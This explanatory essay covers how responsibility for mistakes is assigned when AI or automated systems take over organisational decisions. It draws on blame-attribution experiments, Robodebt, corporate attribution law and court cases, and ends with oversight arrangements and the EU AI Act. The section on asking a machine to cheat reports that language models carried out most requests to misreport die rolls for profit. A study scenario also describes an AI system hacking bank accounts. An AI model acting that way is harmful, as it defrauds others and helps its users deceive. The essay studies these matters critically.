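Colleagues and the public will judge, rightly or wrongly, who is responsible for a mistake, and psychologists have begun to test how AI affects that judgement. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 302, 602, 296 and 601 people. Participants read about a team that processed bank loans and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system. The story did not reveal which of the two was at fault, and participants divided the responsibility between them on a scale from 0 to 100.

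In every experiment, participants assigned more responsibility to the human who worked with an AI than to the human who worked with a colleague. The difference ranged from 7 to about 14 points, or 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations, and it appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human. It seems to arise partly because people think an AI has less freedom to decide for itself. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, so readers can't check that they fixed their analysis in advance. The result doesn't mean that people mainly blame the human. In the first experiment, participants who imagined working with an AI gave themselves 47.8 points out of 100, against 40.8 with a colleague.

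In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), about 160 people read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts to make money. The story made clear who had done what, and participants rated how much the AI and its user were to blame.

| Who chose what | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
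| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The AI chose both | 73.2 | 49.4 |

A manager who tells a system only to recover more money might therefore be blamed less than one who tells it to ignore employers' letters. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking, participants judged the person to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. Adding the AI's developer to the story made the user, but not the AI, seem less of a cause.

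Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such difference between humans and machines. They ran three studies with 628 people in all, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a person and a machine each acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and did so equally for humans and machines. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

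The first two sets of results are compatible, because Nyilasy and colleagues compared a human alongside an AI with a human alongside a colleague, whereas Carro and Lagnado compared the human with the AI. But Carro and Lagnado seem to disagree with Meier and colleagues about whether people judge a human and a machine alike for the same conduct. This may be because the studies differ in their settings and in how independent the machines appear. Carro and Lagnado also list earlier studies that point in both directions. These findings are a poor basis for predicting how the public will react to a particular benefits scandal.

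None of these ratings shows who *deserves* blame. If people readily blame the human beside the machine, they may blame an official who had 30 seconds per file and could not have found the mistake. People also seem to treat blame as a fixed amount to divide up, but the total blame deserved need not be fixed. If B and C could each have cancelled the demand, C's carelessness does not excuse B.

### Asking a machine to cheat

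AI can also change what people are willing to do. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this. In the basic task, participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves and others delegated the reporting to a machine. The results were similar in a study of 597 people and another of 801.

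| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| Through a machine that followed rules they wrote | about 75% |
| Through a machine that learned from examples they chose | about 50% |
| Through a machine for which they set a goal, from accuracy to profit | about 15% |

Someone who writes a rule for cheating has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards "maximize profit" can leave that to the machine. The stakes in the study were a few cents, and the participants weren't officials. Still, a manager who would never write "demand money from people who owe nothing" might be comfortable setting the agency's software to maximise recoveries. That manager's role is harder to see in the result, but the manager doesn't necessarily deserve less blame, because choosing a vague instruction to avoid knowing what it will lead to is itself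 wrong.

Participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language did not ask machines to cheat more often than they asked people, but the machines were more likely to comply. Köbis and colleagues report that three of the four language models they tested carried out 98% of requests for full cheating, and the fourth 79%. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though it cost them money. An explicit ban on misreporting made the models comply less, and worked best at the end of the user's instructions. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But an official can refuse to enact a decision, and an organisation that replaces her with AI should find out whether anything else in its procedure would stop the decisions she would have refused.

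### Robodebt

Responsibility can become hard to assign even when the technology is simple, as the Australian government's Robodebt scheme shows. The scheme aimed to recover supposed overpayments to welfare recipients going back to 2010. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which the government set up in 2022, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme and the Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015.

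The scheme relied heavily on income averaging. Suppose a woman earned $12,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and spent the second half on benefits, earning nothing. Averaging spreads the $12,000 over the whole year, so it looks as if she earned $1,000 in each month on benefits and declared none of it. An expert who wrote a report for the commission explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method in effect assumed stable earnings, which many people without standard full-time jobs, particularly students, don't have.

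The robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, and anyone who understood division could have worked out whom it would get wrong. Yet between July 2015 and November 2019 it raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

Many people had reason to know that something was wrong. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, says that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunals had also ruled against averaging in numerous cases and that oversight agencies had held several inquiries. But when a tribunal cancelled one person's debt, the software still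 averaged the next person's income. Those with the power to end the scheme kept it going until November 2019.

In its preface (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023), the commission calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" and remarks on how little interest there seems to have been in whether the scheme was legal. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces the remark about legality. To reconstruct what had happened, the commission heard from 115 witnesses, held 303 hours of hearings and received more than 958,000 documents from the government.

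The commission held people responsible as well as institutions. Its report criticised individuals and agencies, including the offices of the Information Commissioner and the Ombudsman, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The commission also referred key figures for possible civil and criminal action, but put their names in a sealed chapter, as The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme* reports. A referral is not a finding of guilt. In July 2023, the people who had received the debts could read that referrals had been made, but could not see who had been referred.

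In List's terms, software had taken over much of the enacting in Robodebt, but people still designed and authorised the scheme, and they could understand what they had built. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence that automation leaves nobody responsible. It looks more like diffusion of responsibility, in which several people could have stopped the scheme or pressed much harder for someone to check it.

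### Looking for an earlier choice

Tracing blame to an earlier choice, as with the drunk driver, works well for the people behind Robodebt, because anyone who approved averaging could have foreseen that students and casual workers would get false debts.

Tracing is less certain to succeed with a learned model, which may fail in a way that even a manager who tested it carefully could not have foreseen. One can go further back, to the engineer who chose the training data, but the engineer may have known even less about benefit claims. Tracing may therefore lead to nobody. Jiang and Naumov's search for higher-order responsibility always leads to someone, because it depends only on what agents could have done, not on what they could have known.

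The earlier choice to buy the system may also have been collective. Suppose the agency's rules let the finance director and the head of legal services block a purchase only if both object. The finance director speaks first and doesn't object, so the head of legal services can't stop it. On the strict definition, neither is responsible for the purchase, so anyone who traces the letter back to it finds a second responsibility gap. By then, the finance director may have left. The successor never chose the system, but anyone who keeps it after complaints arrive is responsible for keeping it.

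An individual, like the agency that replaced its officials one vote at a time, may never have made a choice to which the harm can be traced. An official might read every file in January, skim them in March after hundreds of sound recommendations from the AI, and by June approve each one as it appears, without ever deciding to stop reading. If nobody warned her that this happens, it is hard to find a moment when she knew enough to prevent it. Her supervisor may be easier to blame. If the supervisor saw the average time per file fall from ten minutes to twenty seconds and said nothing, that silence was itself a failure, whether or not it can be traced to an earlier one.

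## How the law decides what an organisation knew and did

If the claimant takes the benefits agency to court over its £2,300 demand, a judge may have to decide whether the agency knew that she owed nothing. Many legal wrongs require knowledge or intent as well as harm. Courts settle such questions with attribution rules, which determine whose acts and knowledge count as the organisation's. Judges developed these rules when people did all of an organisation's thinking.

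When the defendant is a person, courts ask separately what she did and what she was thinking. Diamantis (2020), in *The Body Corporate*, gives the example of someone who trips over an extension cord. Whoever put the cord there caused the fall, but he is culpable only if he knew, or should have known, that someone might walk past. When the defendant is a corporation, American courts answer both questions with one rule, which attributes to the corporation what its employees did and thought. If software does an employee's work, a court may therefore have no act or thought to attribute to the corporation.

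### Three attribution rules

Under employer's liability, an organisation answers for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. American lawyers call this *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer") and also use it to decide what a corporation knew or intended.

In Britain and Canada, an organisation is directly at fault only if the wrongdoer is senior enough to be its "directing mind" (Petrin 2026, *AI Accountability from the Outside In*). If the wrongdoer is more junior, the organisation can be liable only as an employer. In 1971, for example, the House of Lords held that a Tesco store manager was too junior for his fault to be Tesco's own.

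Some American courts have also added together what several employees know. In a 1987 case about a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals, the court accepted that if three employees each know a different part of the reporting duty, the bank knows all of it.

To compare the rules, imagine that it is a crime to demand money from someone while knowing that she doesn't owe it, and that the employer's letter proves that the claimant owes nothing. In their simplest versions, the rules give these answers:

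| What happened | Employer's liability | Directing mind | Collective knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A junior official read the letter and sent the demand anyway | guilty | not guilty | guilty |
| One junior official read the letter, and another, who had not read it, sent the demand | not guilty | not guilty | guilty |
| Software processed the letter and sent the demand | not guilty | not guilty | not guilty |

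Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court can combine what different employees knew and attribute to the organisation a belief that no single employee held. But some employee must have known each part of it. If nobody opened a letter, for example, there is no knowledge of its contents to combine.

Britain has recently widened the directing-mind rule. Since December 2023, under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act, an organisation is guilty of fraud and certain other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within his or her authority. The government's 2025 Crime and Policing Bill was meant to extend this to all crimes. The reform makes large organisations easier to convict, because more people's crimes count as theirs. But a senior manager must still commit the crime, with whatever knowledge it requires, so an agency whose software did everything would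 be no easier to convict than before.

How much this matters depends on what the claimant has to prove. If she only has to show that the agency was careless, she can win even if nobody there knew anything about her. Petrin thinks true gaps in liability are probably rare, because one can usually trace harm to a failure in designing, testing or supervising a system. The two remaining gaps are harm that nobody could have foreseen even with reasonable care, and offences that require specific knowledge or intent.

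Diamantis thinks the second gap is large. In a post on Oxford Law Blogs, he argues that many of the most important laws on corporate misconduct require purpose or knowledge. His examples include a program that trades shares on inside information and retailers' programs that settle on the same high prices. If firms face less liability for what software does than for what employees do, they also have a reason to automate before the software is safe. Petrin seems right about most claims for compensation, and Diamantis about serious crimes.

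### Software as part of the corporate mind

Diamantis has proposed two remedies. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020) applies the idea behind Otto's notebook to corporate law. Diamantis argues that courts should sometimes treat a corporation as if it "knows" the information on its servers and "intends" the decisions of its automated systems. The guiding principle is parity. If an algorithm fills an employee's role, a court should ascribe to the corporation the mental state it would have ascribed had employees behaved the same way. If officials had filed hundreds of letters like the employer's and demanded the money every time, a court would probably conclude that the agency knew. Under this proposal, the court should reach the same conclusion when software does the same, without deciding whether software has a mind.

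One objection is that an organisation stores far more than it knows. Dennett's man with the English encyclopaedia had a great deal of information on his shelves but could use none of it. An agency that knew everything on its servers would know about every mistake in its files, including those that nobody could have found. Diamantis says only that courts should *sometimes* ascribe such knowledge, so the proposal needs a test for when they should.

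Parity is also hard to apply when the same behaviour can have different mental causes. Suppose two shops' programs keep matching each other's prices. Human managers whose prices matched might have made an agreement, which is illegal, or might only have watched each other's shop windows, which generally isn't. Asking what employees would have been thinking doesn't settle which of these the programs' behaviour is closer to. Courts have the same difficulty with people, and look for evidence such as emails and meetings. With software, they could look at what its developers told it to maximise and what information it received, though this may not reveal anything like an agreement.

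The proposal also raises a problem of fairness. Diamantis accepts that algorithms can cause harm when everyone involved is innocent, yet a court could still convict the corporation of a knowing crime. The threat of conviction would encourage careful testing, but that is a better reason to make the corporation pay than to declare that it knew what it was doing.

### Software as an employee

The other remedy, which Diamantis (2022) sets out in *Employed Algorithms*, is to treat some algorithms as employees for purposes of liability. A corporation "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls and benefits from it. If the algorithm then causes civil or criminal harm, the corporation would be liable as if a human employee had caused it. Diamantis argues in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that corporations are liable for their employees partly because they are best placed to correct them, and that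 the same reason applies to their algorithms.

This would help most where liability depends only on what an employee did. If an offence requires knowledge, calling the software an employee doesn't establish what it knew. Diamantis himself argued that employer's liability fails because algorithms have no mental states of their own, so for such offences the employment proposal seems to need the corporate-mind proposal as well. Petrin adds that it would be hard to show that an AI system had met the legal requirements for a wrong, or had acted within the scope of its job. If the agency's software began writing to claimants' landlords, for example, it might be unclear whether that was part of its job.

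The control test becomes difficult when forty agencies use one supplier's model. The supplier can retrain the model, while each agency can only choose settings or stop using it. If being able to stop using the model counts as substantial control, all the agencies employ it, and the supplier probably does too. If control requires the ability to change how the model assesses cases, an agency could avoid liability by buying a system it can't adjust, which would be a bad incentive.

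Existing law generally allows only people and legal entities to be agents, and Petrin sees no sign that courts want to change this. American agency law recognises a computer program as an instrument through which someone acts. An overnight demand is therefore already the agency's own act, even if the program isn't treated as an employee, but this rule doesn't establish that the agency had the knowledge it seems to lack.

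### Measuring what an organisation can find out

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, offers a test for when an organisation knows what is on its servers. It starts from the procedures, or "pipelines", that the organisation could use to establish a fact. A pipeline might search the files, have a language model summarise what it finds, and then check the summary. Each pipeline gets a score between 0 and 1:

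score = (1 + cost / reference time)⁻¹ × (1 − total error)

A pipeline usually scores lower the longer it takes, and the reference time sets how long counts as slow. The total error is the chance that at least one of the search, the summary and the check goes wrong. If those errors are independent, it is 1 minus the product of the three success rates. The organisation's score for a fact is the score of its best available pipeline. The organisation "knows" the fact if this score reaches a threshold, which depends on the stakes and the legal standard.

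Suppose the benefits agency had two ways to discover that the employer took the wages back. An official could read the file in 30 minutes and would miss the letter 5% of the time. An AI system could search the file in one minute, with error rates of 4% for the search, 3% for the summary and 2% for the check. Its success rate is 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 91.3%. The reference time is one hour.

| | Official reads the file | AI system searches it |
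|---|---|---|
| Cost term | 1 / (1 + 30/60) = 0.67 | 1 / (1 + 1/60) = 0.98 |
| 1 − total error | 0.95 | 0.913 |
| Score | 0.63 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the agency knows about the wages because it has the AI system, although the official would be right more often. The result depends heavily on the reference time. If the reference time were an eight-hour day, the official's score would rise to 0.89, so the agency would have known before it bought any AI. Perrier leaves the thresholds for future research, which could draw on regulators' guidance and enforcement practice.

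Perrier wants organisations to use cautious estimates of error, based on tests. If the agency tried the AI system on 1,000 files and found 87 mistakes, it could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 12.6%, which gives a score of 0.86. If it tried only 100 files and found 9 mistakes, the limit would be about 21%, and the score would fall to 0.77, so the agency would no longer count as knowing. But an agency that tested less could still be found reckless, because Perrier would treat using a high-stakes system with hardly any testing as evidence of recklessness.

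The formula is also flawed because it counts the mistakes that a check makes but not those it catches. Removing the check from the AI pipeline therefore raises the pipeline's score from 0.90 to 0.92. Measuring the error rate of the whole pipeline would be better, and Perrier already recommends this when the errors are not independent.

A more basic objection is that being able to find something out isn't the same as knowing it. Someone with a phone can look up any country's capital in seconds, but that doesn't mean they know every capital. A search that can reveal that the employer took the wages back can also reveal that it didn't, and gets the same score for both. Taken literally, the formula therefore implies that the agency knows both that the claimant owes nothing and that she owes £2,300. The score measures whether the agency can find out which is true.

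Perrier's legal categories partly deal with this:

- Actual knowledge: the organisation has run a reliable pipeline and has the result.
- Constructive knowledge: it had a good enough pipeline and didn't use it, so it ought to have known.
- Wilful blindness: it suspected the truth and deliberately avoided a cheap, reliable test. In one of Perrier's examples, a regulator warns a financial firm about certain transactions, and a manager tells staff to run no new searches until the next audit.

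If nobody searched the claimant's file, the agency's score of 0.90 is evidence of constructive knowledge. The score is useful to a court because it shows how easily the agency could have avoided its mistake. Unlike Otto, who consults his notebook and acts on what it contains, the agency acted as though the letter did not exist.

It is also unclear which pipelines count as available. One of Perrier's examples is a bank that keeps an outdated system for detecting money laundering, although it has the data and staff to build a better one. Perrier suggests that a regulator could say the bank had constructive knowledge of a scheme it missed. That extends constructive knowledge beyond what the bank could look up to what it could have found by building a better system. But without such an extension, an organisation could reduce what it "knows" by refusing to buy a search tool.

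### Messages that nobody meant to send

Courts have meanwhile had to apply existing rules. In two cases, people relied on a favourable automated message that the organisation had not intended.

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could apply within 90 days of the ticket date, even after travelling. But Air Canada did not accept applications after the trip, according to a page on the same website that the chatbot linked to in its reply. The airline refused Moffatt a refund and argued that it could not be liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including a chatbot.

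In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline made an argument that amounted to treating its chatbot as a separate legal entity. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

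The Australian taxpayer Joseph Pintarich had much more at stake and lost. He owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template, and a computer system produced a letter that the official didn't read before it went out. The letter offered to accept $839,115.43 as a "payout figure", including interest. Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time, but the tax office then said he still owed most of the interest.

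In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant that this payment would clear the whole debt. Two of them nevertheless held that the tax office had never decided to cancel the interest. They said such a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The letter was an outward act, but the official had reached no conclusion about the interest.

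The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the requirement of a mental process was becoming outdated, because agencies already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the letter came out of the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, an agency could disown a letter by pointing to a difference between its wording and what an official had been thinking. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018, as Campbell (2018) reports in *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

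Moffatt won and Pintarich lost mainly because their cases raised different legal questions. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had been careless about what it told customers, which didn't require anyone to have made a decision. Pintarich had to show that someone had used a legal power to cancel interest. On appeal he also tried to argue that the letter created a contract, or that it would be unfair to let the tax office go back on it, but the court held that he had raised these arguments too late.

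The majority expected such cases to be rare and accepted that its account of decisions might not suit every context. It would suit the automated benefits agency badly, because if a decision always required a mental process, there would be no decision when the agency's software forgave a claimant's debt overnight or demanded £2,300. Legislators can avoid this by providing that a program's output counts as the agency's decision, as one Australian law on registering business names already does.

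### Whose knowledge counts when programs make contracts

In *Quoine v B2C2*, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to decide what a company knew when its program made a contract that no person had seen. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency platform. B2C2's programmer had set its software to offer ether, a digital currency, at about 10 bitcoins per unit, far above the normal price, whenever there were few or no other offers. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update some critical systems, so its platform automatically closed out other traders' positions and bought ether for them at B2C2's price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

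Quoine argued that the buyers were mistaken about the price and that B2C2 knew it. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knows this. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side ought to have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But neither side knew about these trades until the programs had made them.

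The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge, from the time of programming until the contract. They asked whether he had written the program when he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept its offer, and whether he meant to exploit this. The court found that he had no such knowledge, so the trades stood. It also held that the buyers' mistake was about how the platform would work, not about a term of the contract. In dissent, Jonathan Mance would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades.

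Because of the period the majority chose, someone who learns of a problem after writing a program, and leaves it running to take advantage, can't rely on having been innocent at the start. By similar reasoning, a manager at the benefits agency who learns in March that the system overlooks employers' letters would know about the problem when the system sends a demand in April.

The majority looked to the programmer because B2C2's software was deterministic. It always gave the same output for the same input, so one could work backwards from the output to what the programmer intended. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers the harder case of AI systems that don't work this way. But the majority's method works because B2C2's programmer had chosen the 10-bitcoin price and could explain why, not simply because the software was deterministic. A trained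 model can also give the same answer to the same file every time, although no programmer decided what that answer should be. If nobody wrote the rule that the software follows, the method may lead to a person who knew nothing relevant, and the company will then count as having known nothing either.

### A supplier as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley applied for jobs with companies that screen candidates with Workday's software, and claims that the software discriminated on the basis of race, age and disability. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let much of the case go ahead, on the theory that Workday, though not the employer, could be liable as the employers' agent. According to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*, the court relied on Mobley's allegations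 that employers had delegated traditional hiring functions to Workday's tools, including rejecting applicants. If those allegations are true, the software took part in the decisions rather than applying the employers' criteria by rote.

The agent in this ruling is the company Workday, not its software, so the court didn't have to decide whether software can be an agent. It also didn't have to find that anyone was biased, because the surviving claims concern disparate impact, in which a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever anyone intended.

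In May 2025 the judge in the Workday case, Rita Lin, allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. As Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she reasoned that both sides could use common evidence to argue about the system's effect on people over 40, however much weight each employer gave to its recommendations. In early 2026 she held that the federal age discrimination law covers job applicants, according to HR Dive. On 22 June 2026 she let claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under that law, an agent is directly liable for what it does itself on an employer's behalf.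 None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

If this reasoning spread to other areas of law, the supplier of the model that forty benefits agencies share could be answerable for any part of their decisions it took over, even if no agency had done anything wrong. But this would not settle what an agency knew.

A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot. Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to someone else's fault. If a wrong requires knowledge, the claimant must still prove that someone had it.

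### Liability and belief

Such rulings are poor evidence about whether organisations really have beliefs, because courts choose attribution rules partly to suit the law they are applying. In a 1995 case about a company that had failed to disclose a purchase of shares, the Privy Council in London held that the investment manager's knowledge counted as the company's, although its board knew nothing. Otherwise, a company could have avoided the duty to disclose by not telling its board. Under a different law, the same company might have counted as knowing only if its board knew. A company can therefore know something for one legal purpose and not for another, but a belief that guides its actions doesn't depend on which statute a court is applying.

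Diamantis uses the philosophy of the extended mind more than most lawyers do, but he says in *The Body Corporate* that he doesn't think corporations really have agency. His proposals concern what courts should *treat* corporations as knowing, so one can accept them and still deny that group agents exist.

The four cases also give little support to List's claim that we can't make sense of some organisations without ascribing attitudes to them. In *Quoine* the majority looked for a programmer's state of mind, and in *Pintarich* for an official's. The decisions in *Moffatt* and *Mobley* didn't depend on what anyone believed. But the courts were answering narrow legal questions with the doctrines available to them, so an eliminativist can't treat their silence about group attitudes as evidence that there are none.

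A functionalist can set aside the legal questions and look at what each organisation did. Three days after the letter to Pintarich, the Australian tax office issued a statement showing that he owed $1,166,902, and its systems kept adding interest. The rest of the organisation never acted as though it had cancelled the debt. So the majority may have been right that the tax office had not decided to cancel the interest, though the continuing charges were better evidence for this than one official's thoughts. Air Canada's staff likewise followed the policy on the web page rather than the chatbot's answer. On a functionalist view, the airline never believed what its chatbot told Moffatt, though it still had to pay.

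## How accountability can follow the change

The claimant may spend years repaying a debt she never owed before a court decides what the benefits agency knew about her wages. Legislators and managers can act before an AI system takes over a judgement, by settling who will check the system, who can stop it, and who will answer to her if it goes wrong.

Schmitz and Bryson argue that such decisions determine whether responsibility gets lost. When it does, they call the structure an "ethics sink", meaning a responsibility gap that people overlook because they have mistaken something for a moral agent. The agency would create one if it told the claimant only that "the system" had assessed her case. On their view, AI never makes this unavoidable, because whoever bought a system that keeps no records, or appointed an overseer who can't intervene, could have done otherwise. The belief that AI is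 unaccountable can also be self-fulfilling, since a buyer who thinks all AI is opaque won't ask for a transparent one.

Their framework for public bodies has three requirements:

1. Keep clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that AI makes or affects.
2. Make sure people can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
3. Introduce AI only where it doesn't damage legitimacy (carrying out the legislature's will faithfully) or stewardship (keeping the state stable and capable over the long term).

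A person who answers for a decision needs discretion over it as well as something to lose. The researcher M. C. Elish calls someone with something to lose but no discretion a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Nobody has to understand a model's inner workings to meet the second requirement. Schmitz and Bryson give the example of a system that highlights the disputed points in two documents. An official can check those points against the documents. But to find any points the system missed, she has to read both documents in full, and then the system has saved her little work. The benefits agency has this problem, because its system missed a letter in the file. Schmitz and Bryson ask for verification only within a range of certainty that the organisation specifies in advance, so the agency could check a random sample of files. This would let it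 estimate how often the system is wrong, but not identify every claimant harmed by a mistake.

An agency could become more accurate and still fail the third requirement. If it uses AI to apply benefits law more accurately and then dismisses most of its officials, it loses the people who would notice a bad rule or keep the office running if the AI supplier goes bankrupt. Schmitz and Bryson think most public bodies are inefficient enough to improve on one aim without harming the other.

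The claim that lost responsibility is a design choice seems broadly right, but designers' options are limited. Braham and van Hees's theorem implies that an agency can decide where gaps in responsibility fall and how often they occur, but can't both share out power and guarantee that one person answers for everything.

### Six arrangements

An agency could meet these requirements with six arrangements.

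| Arrangement | Who acts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Name one person for each judgement that AI takes over | Head of the agency | Before the system starts, and whenever that person leaves |
| Give reviewers time, information and the power to overturn | The named person | Before the system starts, and whenever caseloads grow |
| Record which model version produced each judgement, and from what | Agency's technical staff and the supplier | At the time of each judgement |
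| Give notice of changes and authorise the system again | Supplier gives notice, the named person authorises | Before a new version or a new use |
| Give reasons and hear appeals | Officials who did not handle the case | Before deductions start |
| Secure the right to inspect and test the model | Agency's purchasing staff | Before signing the contract |

Naming a responsible person helps a claimant who keeps being referred to someone else. British finance does something similar under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and requires each senior manager to have a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager only if it shows that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the former chief information officer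 of the bank TSB £81,620 over a failed move to a new computer platform. The officer had not made sure that the bank got enough assurance from its supplier. The case did not involve AI, but a manager who relies on an AI model from a supplier is in much the same position.

The arrangement fails if the name is only a formality. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, says that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart may show that a manager heads the debt department but not whether she has the authority to switch off the model that finds the debts.

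She also can't answer for a model that she isn't allowed to test, so the contract should let the agency run its own files through the model. It should also require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available long enough for the agency to compare the two. Suppliers may refuse, citing trade secrets, and a small agency has little bargaining power. Forty agencies that use the same model could negotiate together and share the cost of testing.

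To repeat the judgement, an investigator needs a record of the file as it stood that day, the prompt, the model version, the output, and any changes an official made afterwards. List endorses a similar proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would continuously record a robot's sensor data and internal states, like an aircraft's flight recorder. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model version, the agency can still read the original output but can't test what the model would have produced with the employer's letter on top of the file.

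If the agency isn't told about updates, it has to discover changes from its own samples. Suppose it sends 1,000 demands a week and checks 50 of them, and an update raises the share of wrong demands from 3% to 6%. In the first week, the checks would find three mistakes on average instead of the usual one or two, which could easily be chance. After eight weeks, they would have found about 24 instead of 12, which is hard to dismiss as chance. By then, about 240 more people would have received wrong demands than under the old version.

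Fresh authorisation can miss small changes that add up. If the named manager must approve only updates that alter more than 2% of findings, twenty updates of 1% each could together alter up to a fifth of them without her approval. Comparing each version with the one she originally approved, instead of the previous one, would prevent this. Using the model for a new purpose should also need approval, even if the model stays the same, for instance when managers start deciding cases with a score meant for sorting files.

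Reasons are useful to a claimant only if she can dispute them. She can't answer "Our system found undeclared income", but if the agency tells her "Your employer reported wages from March to June that you did not declare", she can reply that the employer took the wages back. Even then, most people may not appeal. If 30 of every 1,000 demands are wrong and one in ten of the people who receive those 30 appeals, the agency will hear from three of them. It should treat a successful appeal as a reason to search for similar cases, because otherwise the software will keep making the same mistake, as it did in Robodebt.

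Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to adopt most of these arrangements. Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an assessment that assigns it one of four impact levels. The department must give notice and explanations, offer a way to challenge decisions, keep the right to access and test software it has licensed, and update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The weakness is that departments fill in their own assessments, and a lower score means fewer duties.

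### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists some systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk, and the Act's own list includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The benefits agency would be a "deployer" because it uses such a system, and the supplier would be a "provider".

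The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. According to INNOQ's summary, *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. That minimum is short for a benefits agency. A claimant who repays £2,300 at £50 a month takes 46 months, and the agency could delete the record of why it demanded the money when she had repaid only £300.

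Other duties appear in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what could harm them, how people will oversee the system, and how the agency will handle complaints. The agency sends the results to a regulator and must update the assessment if it "considers" that any of these elements has changed. A supplier's update could alter thousands of findings while leaving the description of the process accurate, so an agency might decide there was nothing to update.

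None of these duties on deployers applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them.

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as benefits and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by product safety law | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that are already in use when the duties start | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

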